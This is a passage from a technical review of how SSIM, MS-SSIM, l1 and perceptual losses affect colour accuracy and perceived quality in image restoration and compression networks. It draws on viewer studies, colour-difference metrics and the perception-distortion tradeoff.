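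Zhao and colleagues also compared enlarged details of the pictures themselves and judged the mixture's to be the best, but they ran no study with viewers. Most of the evidence that the mixture improves perceived quality therefore comes from other formulas, several of which are closely related to SSIM.

### Compression networks do win on MS-SSIM

Networks that compress images are trained to balance file size against a loss on the reconstructed picture, such as MSE or MS-SSIM. In *Joint Autoregressive and Hierarchical Priors for Learned Image Compression* (2018), the version trained on MS-SSIM had the best MS-SSIM on the 24 Kodak photographs, though the version trained on MSE was still competitive. *Human Perceptual Evaluations for Image Compression* (2019) reports that, across the field, training on MSE gives higher PSNR and lower MS-SSIM than training on MS-SSIM. Training on MS-SSIM can therefore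 improve MS-SSIM scores, and the failure in JPEG repair seems specific to that experiment.

Colour shifts also occur in compression. *HLIC* (2021) compared two versions of an existing network at a compression ratio of about 120 to 1. On one photograph, the version trained on MS-SSIM kept reasonable texture in the water but produced a serious colour shift, while the version trained on MSE lost much of the texture. In *Perceptual impact of the loss function on deep-learning image coding performance* (2023), training on MS-SSIM gave a woman's face unnatural skin colours that viewers noticed, but it gave sharper results than most alternatives on a photograph of a domed church.

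The same study found colour shifts and low contrast when it trained on GMSD, a score that compares only how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Shifting every pixel by the same amount doesn't alter those changes, so GMSD doesn't penalise it. This result is what we would expect if networks tend to make the errors that a score penalises least.

Other papers on compression report better-looking results from MS-SSIM. *Learned Image Compression with Discretized Gaussian Mixture Likelihoods and Attention Modules* (2020) found them more pleasing in several heavily compressed photographs, including one of red flowers in front of a brick wall, and reported no colour problem. *Learning Context-Based Non-local Entropy Modeling for Image Compression* (2020) found that MS-SSIM looked much better when files were very small, but that MSE kept more fine detail when they were larger. All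 these judgements rest on a handful of pictures that the researchers selected to make a point. Still, a colour shift seems to be a possible result of training on MS-SSIM, not a certain one, and in very small files it may be less harmful than the blur caused by MSE.

### Later restoration experiments

Recent work on restoration shows the trade-off more clearly than the original experiment. *IAML* (2026), which deals with brightening photographs taken in poor light, adds SSIM to a network's MSE loss. This raised SSIM from 0.8545 to 0.8722 and lowered PSNR from 23.33 to 23.13 decibels. *PRIN* (2026), on the same task, removes SSIM and a term for edges from the loss, which lowered the absolute error but made the structural and perceptual scores worse. Removing the terms that control colour and exposure lowered PSNR by 0.1 decibels and slightly improved SSIM. In both papers, training on SSIM raised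 SSIM but increased pixel error, as expected when training succeeds in improving a proxy. The differences are small, and neither experiment isolates colour.

In *Analyzing the Impact of Loss Functions on Dehazing Effectiveness* (2024), Murtaza, Khairuddin and colleagues trained a network to remove haze using ℓ1, SSIM, MS-SSIM and several combinations, always alongside an adversarial loss. On patches from the test images, ℓ1 had a higher PSNR than MS-SSIM (21.52 against 20.62 decibels) but the lowest SSIM of all the losses tested. Contrary to the usual account, the researchers judged the MS-SSIM outputs to be closer to the reference in colour, while the ℓ1 outputs looked slightly too warm and kept more haze.

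That is a weak counterexample, because there were only five test images and PSNR varied by about 4 decibels from patch to patch. The adversarial loss may also have kept the colours plausible whichever loss it was combined with. Haze washes out contrast and colour together, so a loss that rewards restoring contrast could also bring back some colour.

Newer networks may also shift colours less because they make smaller errors overall. *The Devil is in the Dark Pixels* (2026) compares 13 losses on NAFNet, a modern denoising network. Trained with SSIM, NAFNet reached a PSNR of 38.78 decibels on one test set and 38.85 on another. If these figures cover all three colour channels, the typical error was just under 3 levels. That includes remaining noise, so any uniform bias must usually have been smaller, and could hardly have turned a sky visibly grey. These results show nothing like the collapse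 in JPEG repair, though easier inputs may explain part of the difference, and a good average can hide a few bad pictures.

Cho, Ferradans and colleagues (2026) found that a modern restoration network still often produced artefacts when they trained it on SSIM alone. The network, described in *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines*, has 75 million weights and estimates what a photograph would have looked like without noise. Engineers can use this estimate in place of a missing reference when they test the software that turns raw sensor data into a finished photograph. Adding a loss that compares features from VGG, a network pre-trained to recognise objects, reduced the artefacts. Cho and colleagues concluded that SSIM alone is not a sufficient training signal.

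This supports the general warning more than the specific one about colour, because Cho and colleagues do not describe the artefacts as colour errors. Their loss also differs from the usual one. It rewards an estimate for having the same SSIM with the camera's photograph as the true reference has, and many different images can meet that condition. Even with their full combination of losses, some estimates differed from the true reference in colour and sharpness but gave comparable scores.

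Few engineers now seem to train on a structural score alone. The original loss for 3D Gaussian splatting, a method for rendering a scene from new viewpoints, was ℓ1 plus SSIM, and *Drop-In Perceptual Optimization for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) describes this loss as widely used. *PaaF* (2026), a compression method, offers different losses for different aims, and trains on ℓ1 plus single-scale SSIM for users who want the highest possible MS-SSIM.

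## Whether people prefer the images that score higher

Zhao and colleagues ran no study with viewers, but other researchers have asked people to choose between images from networks trained on different losses. Viewers strongly preferred greyscale images from networks trained on SSIM or MS-SSIM to those from networks trained on pixel losses, but with colour photographs MS-SSIM had no statistically significant advantage over ℓ1.

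### Why agreement with ratings is not enough

Researchers usually test a quality score on a fixed set of damaged images that people have already rated, and the score passes if it ranks the images much as those people did. Such a set contains only the kinds of damage its makers chose to include, mostly compression, blur and added noise.

Training is a harder test. Suppose the score of an image $x$ is its quality to a viewer plus an error:

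$$S(x)=Q(x)+e(x)$$

A high correlation with ratings means that the error varies much less than the quality across the images in the collection. Training adjusts the outputs to raise $S$, which can happen through an increase in either the quality or the error. If some kind of image has a large positive error, optimisation tends to move towards it, even if the collection contained nothing like it. A sky whose colour shifts while its texture stays perfect could be such an image.

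A metric's agreement with viewers can fall sharply when the kind of damage changes, even when the metric isn't used for training. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (2021), Ding, Ma and colleagues found that MS-SSIM had a rank correlation of 0.93 with viewers' ratings on a standard collection of photographs with artificial damage, but 0.25 on a collection of 300 images that had been through denoising programs.

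### Finding the way back to the reference

Ding and colleagues first tested whether optimising a quality score would recover the reference image, using 17 scores that each compare an image with a reference. They used no restoration network. A program started from pure noise, or from a JPEG copy of the reference, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to improve the score. This is far easier than restoration, because the score is calculated against the reference at every step.

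Every search ended with a much better score than it started with, but many of the scores produced images that looked worse than the starting point, often with artefacts peculiar to the score. The searches using MS-SSIM, DISTS and NLPD led back to the reference image. DISTS compares features from the pre-trained network VGG, and NLPD models the early stages of human vision.

Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the information each score discards. Only the reference itself gets the best MS-SSIM value. The scores that failed first reduce an image to a smaller set of features, so many different images can get the same score. GMSD is an especially simple case. It measures how much the local error varies across the picture, so an image with a large but uniform error gets a perfect score. The scores that can give a wrong image the best value generally recovered more structure when starting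 from the JPEG than from noise, because a JPEG already has roughly the right local brightness.

The result for MS-SSIM agrees with the earlier argument that the correct colours always score highest. It is much less informative about trained networks, because they cannot change each pixel freely until no error remains.

### Eleven losses and four tasks

In the second experiment, Ding and colleagues used ten of the 17 scores, plus ℓ1, as training losses. With each loss, they trained four networks, 44 in all, on the same 4,744 photographs: one to remove strong noise, one to remove blur, one for super-resolution from one pixel in every sixteen, and one to compress images to at most a quarter of a bit per pixel. For scores designed for greyscale, such as MS-SSIM, they averaged the scores for the red, green and blue channels.

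Every network trained on ℓ1 first and then switched to its own loss. The training patches were 192 pixels wide, which leaves room for the coarsest comparison in MS-SSIM, with its span of 176 pixels. (Zhao and colleagues had used patches of 31 pixels.)

Twenty-five people aged 18 to 22 then compared the results on 20 new photographs. They saw two restored versions with the reference between them, could zoom in and take as long as they liked, and chose the version with better quality. Each of the 4,400 pairs received judgements from at least five people. A statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, converted these choices into a ranking score $\mu$ for each loss, such that

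$$P(\text{viewer prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\frac{e^{\mu_i}}{e^{\mu_i}+e^{\mu_j}}$$

If one loss has a ranking score 1 higher than another's, a viewer would therefore choose its image about 73 per cent of the time. The table gives the ranking scores and overall ranks of four of the eleven losses.

| Training loss | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.65 (2nd) | 0.20 (5th) | 1.02 (4th) | 1.53 (4th) |
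| MS-SSIM | 0.70 (1st) | 0.32 (4th) | 1.20 (3rd) | 1.58 (3rd) |
| LPIPS | 0.45 (joint 3rd) | 3.10 (2nd) | 1.88 (2nd) | 2.35 (2nd) |
| DISTS | 0.39 (5th) | 3.23 (1st) | 2.50 (1st) | 2.61 (1st) |

MS-SSIM ranked slightly above ℓ1 in all four tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They correspond to a viewer choosing MS-SSIM between 51 and 55 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues call this surprising, because MS-SSIM predicts ratings on the standard collections far better than ℓ1 does. Poor training doesn't explain the result, because in 43 of the 44 cases the network trained on a score also had the best average on that score. The only exception was an ℓ1 network, so training on MS-SSIM did raise MS-SSIM here, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

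A small advantage could still exist, because twenty photographs is a small sample and starting every network from ℓ1 may have made the final results more alike.

### Texture decides most of the ranking

The two losses based on learned features, LPIPS and DISTS, beat all the others in three of the four tasks: deblurring, super-resolution and compression. In deblurring, the scores imply that a viewer would choose the DISTS result over the MS-SSIM one about 95 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues attribute the advantage to the need, in all three tasks, to supply detail that the input has lost. LPIPS and DISTS represent fine texture explicitly, and DISTS is designed to tolerate one patch of grass being replaced by another. Denoising mostly requires telling signal from noise, and LPIPS and DISTS sometimes left noise in smooth areas because it resembled texture.

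Networks trained on MS-SSIM often produced blurred images, as those trained on ℓ1 did. SSIM rewards full contrast only where a network can at least partly predict the pattern, so guessing the position of each blade of grass does not raise the score.

The experiment also shows that agreement with ratings poorly predicts success in training. Among the ten scores other than ℓ1, VSI (which gives more weight to errors in conspicuous regions) agreed best with the ratings in the TID2013 collection, with a rank correlation of 0.89. LPIPS was second from the bottom at 0.67. As a training loss, however, LPIPS beat VSI in every task. ℓ1 also beat VSI, FSIM, GMSD and VIF (a measure of how much of the reference's information survives) in every task.

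Ding and colleagues then ranked the 11 networks for each task by each score and compared these rankings with the viewers'. For deblurring, the rank correlation was 0.13 for MS-SSIM, 0.86 for LPIPS and 0.89 for DISTS. For denoising, it was 0.56 for MS-SSIM and 0.35 for DISTS. These figures are rough because there were only 11 networks per task, but they suggest that the best score for judging a network depends on its task.

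The same four researchers had designed DISTS, so its first places should be treated with some caution. But DISTS had no special role in the test, and LPIPS, from a different group, did almost as well except in super-resolution. Ding and colleagues also recommend MS-SSIM and ℓ1 as robust and simple, and note that LPIPS and DISTS are slow to compute and hard to interpret.

### A strong preference for structure, in greyscale

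The best evidence for structural losses comes from Snell and colleagues, who trained autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code, then reconstructs the image from that code. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the training loss determines which parts of the image the code preserves.

Their first autoencoders worked on images of 32 × 32 pixels and were trained to optimise either SSIM or MSE. Viewers recruited online saw the original between the two reconstructions and picked the reconstruction they preferred. In the larger of two studies, 20 people judged 100 different pictures each and chose the SSIM version for 86.25 per cent of them. Individual viewers chose it for between 63 and 99 per cent of their pictures.

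The next test compared three losses, MS-SSIM, MSE and ℓ1, on pictures of 96 × 96 pixels. Twenty people each ranked the three reconstructions of 50 pictures, and they put the MS-SSIM one first in 709 of 1,000 rankings, against about 333 expected by chance. With a variational autoencoder, a related design whose codes include a random element, the MS-SSIM reconstruction came first in 992 of 1,000.

Viewers seem to have preferred the MS-SSIM reconstructions for their detail. These kept features that the pixel losses blurred, such as the faces of a monkey and a cat, or construction cranes in the background. The advantage was smaller for simple pictures with little texture. But even when viewers ranked MS-SSIM second or third, Snell and colleagues saw no obvious defect in its output.

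Snell and colleagues describe human judgement as the definitive test, and contrast their work with that of Zhao and colleagues, who relied on formulas. That is a fair point about sharpness and texture, but their viewers could not judge the colour defect that Zhao and colleagues had reported, because Snell and colleagues converted all the pictures to greyscale before training. Their super-resolution experiment also used only luma, and they assessed the results with formulas instead of viewers. On Set5, training on MS-SSIM gave a slightly lower PSNR than training on MSE (30.35 decibels against 30.52) and a slightly higher SSIM (0.868 against 0.862).

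It is unclear why viewers clearly preferred structural losses in Snell and colleagues' study but not in Ding and colleagues' later one. Snell and colleagues used small pictures and heavy compression, and trained a separate autoencoder from scratch on each loss. Ding and colleagues used larger networks already trained with ℓ1. The studies also differed in colour, and mild colour errors might have offset some of MS-SSIM's advantage in texture in the later study, but neither study can test this. A simple test would be to show viewers the same outputs in colour and in greyscale.

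### Generative restoration in 2026

Many newer restoration methods are generative, meaning they invent plausible detail where the input has lost it. The leading type is the diffusion model, which builds an image by repeatedly removing noise. The detail it invents often looks convincing but rarely matches the reference pixel for pixel, so it tends to lower scores that compare the output with the reference.

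Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*, compared scores for many restoration methods on the same 100 images. As the methods' results became more realistic, their PSNR and SSIM often fell. LPIPS scores reflected the improvement from networks trained with an adversarial loss, but they could be better for those networks than for diffusion models whose results looked better. This is a position paper, and the researchers selected its example pictures.

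In a test with viewers, SUPIR, a diffusion model, was judged at least as good as HAT, a network trained for high PSNR, in 83.5 per cent of comparisons overall. For hand-drawn pictures, however, HAT was judged at least as good as SUPIR in 77.7 per cent of comparisons.

Researchers still rely on PSNR and SSIM. Yu and colleagues checked the papers for 26 restoration methods published between 2014 and 2025. They found that 96 per cent reported PSNR and 85 per cent SSIM, but only 19 per cent included a study with viewers. Half of the papers that could have reported LPIPS did so. Newer scores that need no reference image, such as MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA, follow the progress of generative methods better, but a simple sharpening filter can raise them. Training or tuning a network on one of these scores could therefore produce harsh, oversharpened pictures.

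*How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also found that viewers generally preferred generative results. In it, 56 people rated 7,080 images from 20 methods. The best diffusion model averaged 2.78 out of 4 for overall quality, while the two networks trained for high PSNR averaged 1.63 and 1.43. Viewers did not rate every generative method highly, and a general-purpose image generator averaged only 1.40. Diffusion models sometimes added too much detail, such as coarse skin or extra railings, and most methods did badly on crowds, hands and text. Yin and colleagues tested only scores that need no reference image, so their results do not show how well PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS would have predicted the ratings.

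*VHA* (2026) tests these scores on a narrower question than preference. It asked 200 people to rate 540 super-resolution outputs for hallucination, meaning content the network added that was not in the original. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.16 for PSNR, 0.01 for SSIM, 0.08 for LPIPS and 0.07 for DISTS. DISTS and LPIPS were the best losses in three of the four tasks in 2021, so a score that encourages attractive texture can be nearly useless for detecting invented content. All six methods in the test were generative, and similar images are harder to rank than very different ones, which may have lowered the correlations somewhat.

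A score may also agree with people's ratings for one type of network but not for another. *DISRQAD* (2026), a dataset of 14,000 rated super-resolution outputs, compares scores with ratings separately for diffusion models and other methods, because a single correlation over both groups could hide poor agreement in one of them.

### What viewers reveal about colour

None of these studies asked viewers to rate colour on its own. Yin and colleagues collected separate ratings for detail, sharpness and whether objects looked right, so greyish skin on a restored face could lower only the overall quality rating. Ding and colleagues asked which image was better, so their ranking combines colour with everything else.

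They did notice colour faults when they inspected the pictures themselves. In a compressed photograph of an aeroplane, the network trained on VIF produced dull colours and exaggerated contrast, and the one trained on NLPD shifted the image towards red. In denoising, training on GMSD gave a dark result, probably because GMSD ignores local brightness. The shift towards red matters most for the argument about MS-SSIM, because optimising with NLPD had recovered the reference image in the recovery test. A metric can therefore pass that test and still train a network that gets colours wrong.

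Ding and colleagues say MS-SSIM and NLPD were designed for greyscale, and argue that applying them to red, green and blue separately ignores hue and saturation. But they do not describe any specific picture in which training on MS-SSIM produced wrong colours. In four further examples, one for each task, PSNR for the MS-SSIM network was within 0.25 decibels of PSNR for the ℓ1 network. If these figures cover all three channels, those pictures are unlikely to have a large colour shift, and they certainly did not repeat the 5-decibel loss in Zhao and colleagues' JPEG repair. Starting from ℓ1 may have given the networks good colours that later training on MS-SSIM mostly preserved.

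More direct evidence comes from BAPPS, a collection of image patches that people compared in pairs. One part contains the output of colourisation methods, so the two versions in a pair differ mainly in colour. For each measure, the table, from the appendix to Ding and colleagues' paper, gives the average percentage of human votes that went to the version with the better score. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

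| Score | Colourisation | Video deblurring | Frame interpolation | Super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 62.4 | 59.0 | 54.3 | 64.2 |
| SSIM | 52.2 | 58.3 | 54.8 | 61.3 |
| MS-SSIM | 52.2 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 63.8 |
| LPIPS | 62.5 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 70.5 |
| DISTS | 62.7 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 71.0 |

Frame interpolation creates extra frames between those of a video. In colourisation, SSIM and MS-SSIM predicted people's preferences barely better than chance, while PSNR did as well as the learned features. In the other three tasks, PSNR and MS-SSIM were within 3 percentage points of each other. The metrics' formulas would lead us to expect this pattern.

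LPIPS had some advantage here because its makers fitted its weights to judgements from BAPPS, but this does not affect the comparison between PSNR and MS-SSIM. Colourisation errors can also be much larger than the colour shifts of a restoration network, and the table shows how well the scores match people's judgements of finished images, not what happens when a network trains on them. The closest evidence from viewers about training is still the unnatural skin colour they noticed in the 2023 compression study.

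## Ways to keep colours right, and what each costs

Zhao and colleagues limited the colour shifts that come from training with MS-SSIM by adding ℓ1 to the loss. This is still the fix that takes the least extra work, but ℓ1 penalises a wrong colour like any other pixel error. Other methods measure colour directly during training or correct it in the network's output.

### Why ℓ1 keeps correcting small colour errors

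How strongly a loss corrects a colour depends on its slope, meaning how fast the loss falls as the bias shrinks. Take one channel of a flat patch. Let $b$ be the remaining bias and $\mu$ the reference level, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the bias is small, the slopes are

$$\text{luminance term: } \frac{b}{\mu^2},\qquad \text{MSE: } 2b,\qquad \ell_1\text{: } 1$$

The table gives the slopes for the blue channel of a bright sky, where the reference level is 230 and the output is too low.

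| Remaining bias | Luminance term | MSE | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 levels | 0.110 | 0.157 | 1 |
| 10 levels | 0.051 | 0.078 | 1 |
| 2 levels | 0.010 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 1 level | 0.005 | 0.008 | 1 |

As a colour error shrinks, the slope of MSE falls as quickly as that of the luminance term. This does little harm when a network trains on MSE alone, because the slopes for noise and lost texture shrink in the same way. But SSIM is very sensitive to faint noise, so an MSE term combined with it soon becomes too weak to matter. That may be why Zhao and colleagues got better denoising from MS-SSIM with ℓ1 than with ℓ2. In their mixture, ℓ1 corrects a 2-level bias in this sky about 20 times as strongly as the luminance term does.

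ℓ1 also fades eventually if the patch contains noise. Some pixels are then too high and others too low, so their gradients partly cancel. With random errors of 5 levels (standard deviation) around a 2-level bias, the slope of ℓ1 falls to about 0.31, still about six times the luminance term's pull in the same mixture. In dark channels, ℓ1 is hardly needed. At a reference level of 20, an output that is 2 levels too low gives the luminance term a slope of about 1.5.

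A later comparison of losses supports adding ℓ1 to MS-SSIM, but less strongly than the original experiment did. In *Training a Task-Specific Image Reconstruction Loss*, Mustafa, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2022) trained two super-resolution networks, a denoiser and a JPEG-repair network with each of eight losses and tested them on three collections of photographs. The mixture of MS-SSIM and ℓ1 had a higher PSNR than MS-SSIM alone in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But ℓ1 alone beat the mixture in all nine comparisons outside denoising, whereas the mixture had won all three tasks in Zhao and colleagues' main comparison. MS-SSIM alone also did not collapse in JPEG repair. On one collection it reached 26.37 decibels, compared with 26.71 for ℓ1.

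ℓ1 costs almost nothing to compute. Its main weakness is that it measures distance in red, green and blue values, which says little about how visible an error is. It can also favour a dull median when the input leaves the colour open.

### Losses on chroma and in Lab

A chroma loss compares only the two colour-difference signals, Cb and Cr. In the greyed sky used earlier, where (120, 170, 230) became (140, 170, 210), Cb is wrong by about 13 levels and Cr by about 12, while luma is wrong by only 4. A sky that is too bright but otherwise correct has no chroma error, so this loss needs another term to control brightness.

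CIELAB, or Lab for short, has one axis for lightness (L) and two for colour (a, from green to red, and b, from blue to yellow). The oldest standard colour difference, ΔE76, is the straight-line distance between two colours in this space:

$$\Delta E_{76}=\sqrt{(\Delta L)^2+(\Delta a)^2+(\Delta b)^2}$$

*Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (Afifi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of colour loss in a camera pipeline, the software that turns raw sensor data into a finished photograph. Separate small networks control brightness, contrast and colour, and the colour network adjusts only Cb and Cr. The chroma loss is the ℓ1 distance between these adjusted values and the reference values. The total loss also includes ΔE76, ordinary ℓ1, SSIM, a loss on features from the object-recognition network VGG, and several terms that stop one stage from doing another's work.

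The evidence that the colour terms helped is weak. Afifi and colleagues started from ℓ1 alone and added one term at a time. Adding SSIM and VGG features raised PSNR from 26.80 to 27.07 decibels. Adding ΔE76 then raised it to 27.08, and adding the chroma loss raised it to 27.09. Removing either colour term from the complete loss lowered PSNR from 27.49 to just under 27 decibels, but removing any other single term lowered it to between 26.89 and 27.20. These tests measured only PSNR and SSIM, so they don't show how the colour terms affected colour accuracy.

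The finished pipeline had a smaller colour error than LiteISP on one collection of photographs but a larger one on another, as measured by CIEDE2000, a later colour-difference formula in which lower is better. On photographs from a Samsung phone, the pipeline's average error was 3.91, against 5.52 for LiteISP, the competitor closest to it in PSNR. On MIT-Adobe FiveK, a collection from many cameras, the pipeline had a slightly higher SSIM than LiteISP (0.742 against 0.740) but a larger colour error (10.74 against 9.69).

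Twenty people also compared the pipeline's versions of 45 scenes with those from the phone's own software and Adobe Lightroom. The pipeline got 53.2 per cent of the votes for colour quality. The voters judged how good and natural the colours looked rather than how closely they matched a reference, and the three systems differ in far more than their losses.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Based Color Restoration for Low-Light Image Enhancement*, Lu and Miaou (2026) leave an existing network for brightening dark photographs unchanged and train a second network to correct the colours of its output, given by the a and b values. The second network searches a library of 800 photographs for one with similar texture and structure, and uses that photograph's overall colour distribution as a guide. The second network's loss combines ℓ1 on a and b, a comparison of colour histograms, SSIM and VGG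 features.

On 15 test pictures, this lowered the CIEDE2000 error from 8.91 to 8.40 and the average error in a and b from 5.27 to 4.71. SSIM rose only from 0.835 to 0.836. A colour loss can penalise a wrong colour, but it can't supply information that the input lacks. When Lu and Miaou removed the library photograph but kept nearly the same losses, the CIEDE2000 error was 9.06, worse than without the second network.

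Lu and Miaou conclude that the network needs a colour guide chosen for each picture. Their results only partly support this, because using a random library photograph as the guide achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement in CIEDE2000. The guide can also make colours less accurate, since half of the histogram loss pulls the output towards the colours of a different scene. On artificially darkened pictures, the second network slightly increased the colour error of their main brightening network. It is also much larger, with about 83 million weights, against 0.06 million in the brightening network it corrects.

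### Colour-difference formulas and FLIP

CIEDE2000 adjusts Lab distances because equal distances in Lab only roughly match equal perceived differences. For example, it divides a difference in colour strength by a factor that grows with the strength of the colours. The table gives several scores for flat patches with a constant bias in each channel. The two grey patches have the same MSE, as do the two blue ones.

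| Error | PSNR | SSIM | ΔE76 | CIEDE2000 | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey made 10 levels lighter | 28.1 dB | 0.997 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.15 |
| Mid-grey tinted purple | 28.1 dB | 0.997 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 0.26 |
| Blue sky made 16 levels lighter | 23.9 dB | 0.995 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 0.24 |
| Blue sky made greyer | 23.9 dB | 0.995 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 0.25 |

PSNR and SSIM don't distinguish a tint from a change of brightness in either pair. All three colour measures clearly separate the two greys, but for the sky only ΔE76 rates the loss of colour much worse than the extra brightness. CIEDE2000 gives the loss less weight because the original sky was fairly saturated. That is right if people tolerate such changes in saturated colours, but it weakens the penalty for dull colours in particular. Afifi and colleagues chose ΔE76 for training because it is faster to compute, and kept CIEDE2000 for evaluation.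 Lu and Miaou also evaluate with CIEDE2000 but train on simpler distances.

FLIP, in the last column, runs from 0 (no difference) to 1. Andersson, Nilsson and colleagues (2020) designed it for computer graphics, where researchers often compare two images by switching between them on the same spot of the screen. FLIP first blurs both images to remove detail too fine to see. The amount of blur depends on the screen and the viewing distance, and differs between brightness and colour. At the default setting, for a viewer 70 centimetres from a 4K monitor, the single-pixel checkerboard that SSIM scored misleadingly blurs into almost plain grey.

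The program then converts the colours to Lab and reduces the a and b values in dark areas, because colour differences look larger in bright light. It measures the distance with a formula, called HyAB, that suits large differences:

$$\Delta E_{\text{HyAB}}=|\Delta L|+\sqrt{(\Delta a)^2+(\Delta b)^2}$$

After rescaling this distance to a colour difference $\Delta E_c$ between 0 and 1, it compares edges and isolated points in the two images to get a feature difference $\Delta E_f$, also between 0 and 1. The result at each pixel is

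$$\Delta E=(\Delta E_c)^{\,1-\Delta E_f}$$

A missing edge can therefore only increase the colour difference. When the edges match, as they do under a uniform bias, the result depends only on colour.

FLIP does not account for masking, the way busy texture hides errors, so it can exaggerate noise in grass or gravel, which SSIM penalises less. In a test with viewers, Andersson and colleagues found that FLIP's difference maps matched what people saw substantially better on average than those of other methods. Andersson's colleagues include Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, who wrote the critique of SSIM discussed earlier. They also report that FLIP worked as a training loss in initial tests, but leave a thorough evaluation to future work.

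### Learned features and adversarial training

Losses based on learned features, such as VGG and LPIPS, encourage convincing texture, and viewers ranked networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS highly in Ding and colleagues' experiment. But different images can have the same features. Mustafa and colleagues found that VGG and LPIPS both needed an ℓ2 term to give acceptable results, and they had to search for the right balance between the two terms. Computing the gradient took 22 milliseconds for VGG and 1 millisecond for ℓ1.

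It is unclear how much these losses protect colour. Lu and Miaou state that these losses reward texture and structure more than accurate colour, but they do not test this. LPIPS certainly responds to colour, since it predicted people's choices between colourised patches about as well as PSNR did.

Adversarial training uses a discriminator, a network that tries to tell restored images from real photographs. The discriminator can reject colours that rarely occur in photographs, such as the sepia tint of an averaged colourisation. It is much less likely to reject a grey sky, because many real skies are grey. An adversarial loss used alone can produce realistic images that differ substantially from the input, so engineers combine it with a loss that compares the output with its reference, and this second loss has to keep the colours correct.

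### The perception–distortion tradeoff

Better realism and lower error can conflict even for an ideal network. Blau and Michaeli proved this in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018), using two quantities. Distortion is the average difference between each output and its own reference. Perceptual quality, in their sense, depends on how far the outputs as a group differ statistically from real images as a group, with no pairing of output and reference. Let $X$ be the original, $Y$ the damaged input and $\hat X$ the output. The best perceptual quality possible at a distortion of at most $D$ is

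$$P(D)=\min_{p(\hat x|y)} d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D$$

Here $\Delta$ compares two images, $d$ measures the distance between two probability distributions, and the minimum is over all restoration methods. A lower $P$ means better perceptual quality. Blau and Michaeli proved that $P(D)$ never rises as the permitted distortion $D$ grows, and that the curve is convex if $d$ is convex in its second argument, as most common distances are. With a convex curve, each further equal reduction in $D$ raises $P(D)$ by at least as much as the one before.

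For the patch that is equally likely to be red or green, the olive average has the lowest expected MSE, but no original patch is olive, so anyone who looked at many outputs could tell that they were not real. A network that picked red or green at random would produce the right mixture of colours, but with exactly double the expected MSE. The expected MSE also doubles whenever a network draws its answer at random from the plausible originals, because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice the variance.

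Replacing MSE with SSIM does not avoid the tradeoff, because the proof holds for any $\Delta$ that compares an output with its reference. On the red-or-green patch, the best answer under SSIM is also a compromise. For a channel equally likely to be 200 or 40, the expected luminance term is highest at the geometric mean, about 89, so the best single answer is (89, 89, 40), a darker olive. If a network can't predict a texture's pattern at all, a smooth patch gets the best expected SSIM, even though the original was rough. Changing the measure can still change how severe the tradeoff is.

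If the input determines the average colour of a region, a restored image can get that colour right at any point on the tradeoff curve. Every plausible original has the same average colour in that region, and so do the mean of those originals and any random draw from them, so moving along the curve changes only the texture. A network that always makes skies greyer is therefore worse than it needs to be, since removing the constant bias would lower the squared error and normally bring the outputs closer to real photographs too. The tradeoff affects colour itself only when the input leaves the colour uncertain, as in colourisation.

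The theorem also describes the best possible methods, and real networks can fall well short of them. In the super-resolution contest that Chen and colleagues report, the winner of both rankings had a PSNR of 33.73 decibels and a perceptual score of 4.79. The runner-up on the perceptual score had nearly the same score, 4.77, but a PSNR of only 25.61 decibels. The perceptual score differs from Blau and Michaeli's quantity because some of its components compare each output with its reference. Even so, the 8-decibel gap suggests that the runner-up lost far more accuracy than was necessary for its level of realism.

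### Losses that look for a network's own faults

Mustafa and colleagues argue that a good loss only has to detect the faults that a particular restoration method produces, even if it can't predict how people rate images in general. To build such a loss, they trained small discriminators at eight resolutions to tell a single photograph from damaged copies of it. The damage included random noise for denoising and compression for JPEG repair. They then froze the discriminators and trained a restoration network to minimise the squared difference between their internal responses to its output and to the reference.

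People recruited online saw the reference with two restored versions and chose the one that looked closer to it. The study compared every pair of losses on 50 pictures for each of the four networks. The new loss ranked first for all four, though for one of the two super-resolution networks it nearly tied with MS-SSIM plus ℓ1. For that network, its margin over ℓ2 corresponds to about 95 per cent of people preferring the new loss, although the two differed in PSNR by less than half a decibel.

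Mustafa and colleagues then used all eight losses to predict human ratings on an improved version of the TID2013 collection. How well a loss predicted ratings had little to do with how well it had trained networks. This evidence is rough because it comes from only eight losses, but it agrees with what Ding and colleagues found using a different set.

Two further tests support fitting a loss to its task. A JPEG-repair network produced visibly better results with discriminators trained on compression damage than with discriminators trained on noise. The compression discriminators worked well as a loss even though they failed to separate natural photographs from scrambled ones, and so had not learned what real images look like in general.

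This suggests that a learned loss should be trained on the colour errors that the restoration network tends to make. Mustafa and colleagues trained their discriminators on noise, compression and lost resolution instead, and did not measure colour separately. Their loss gave the highest PSNR in all 12 comparisons, which makes large colour shifts unlikely, but training a version on deliberately greyed or tinted copies of images would be a more direct test.

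### Correcting colour after generation

Diffusion models can also shift colours, although they are usually trained with squared error, not SSIM. *Easing Color Shifts in Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2023) describes colour shifts in earlier work on image generation, such as whole pictures coming out too red. The shift was worse in larger images and changed as training continued. The survey *Diffusion Models, Image Super-Resolution And Everything* (2024) links colour shifts in super-resolution to small training batches and short training, but says the cause needs further analysis.

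The usual repair takes the colours from the damaged input, which in super-resolution normally has them about right. For each channel $c$, a program gives the output $z$ the same mean and standard deviation as the input $x$:

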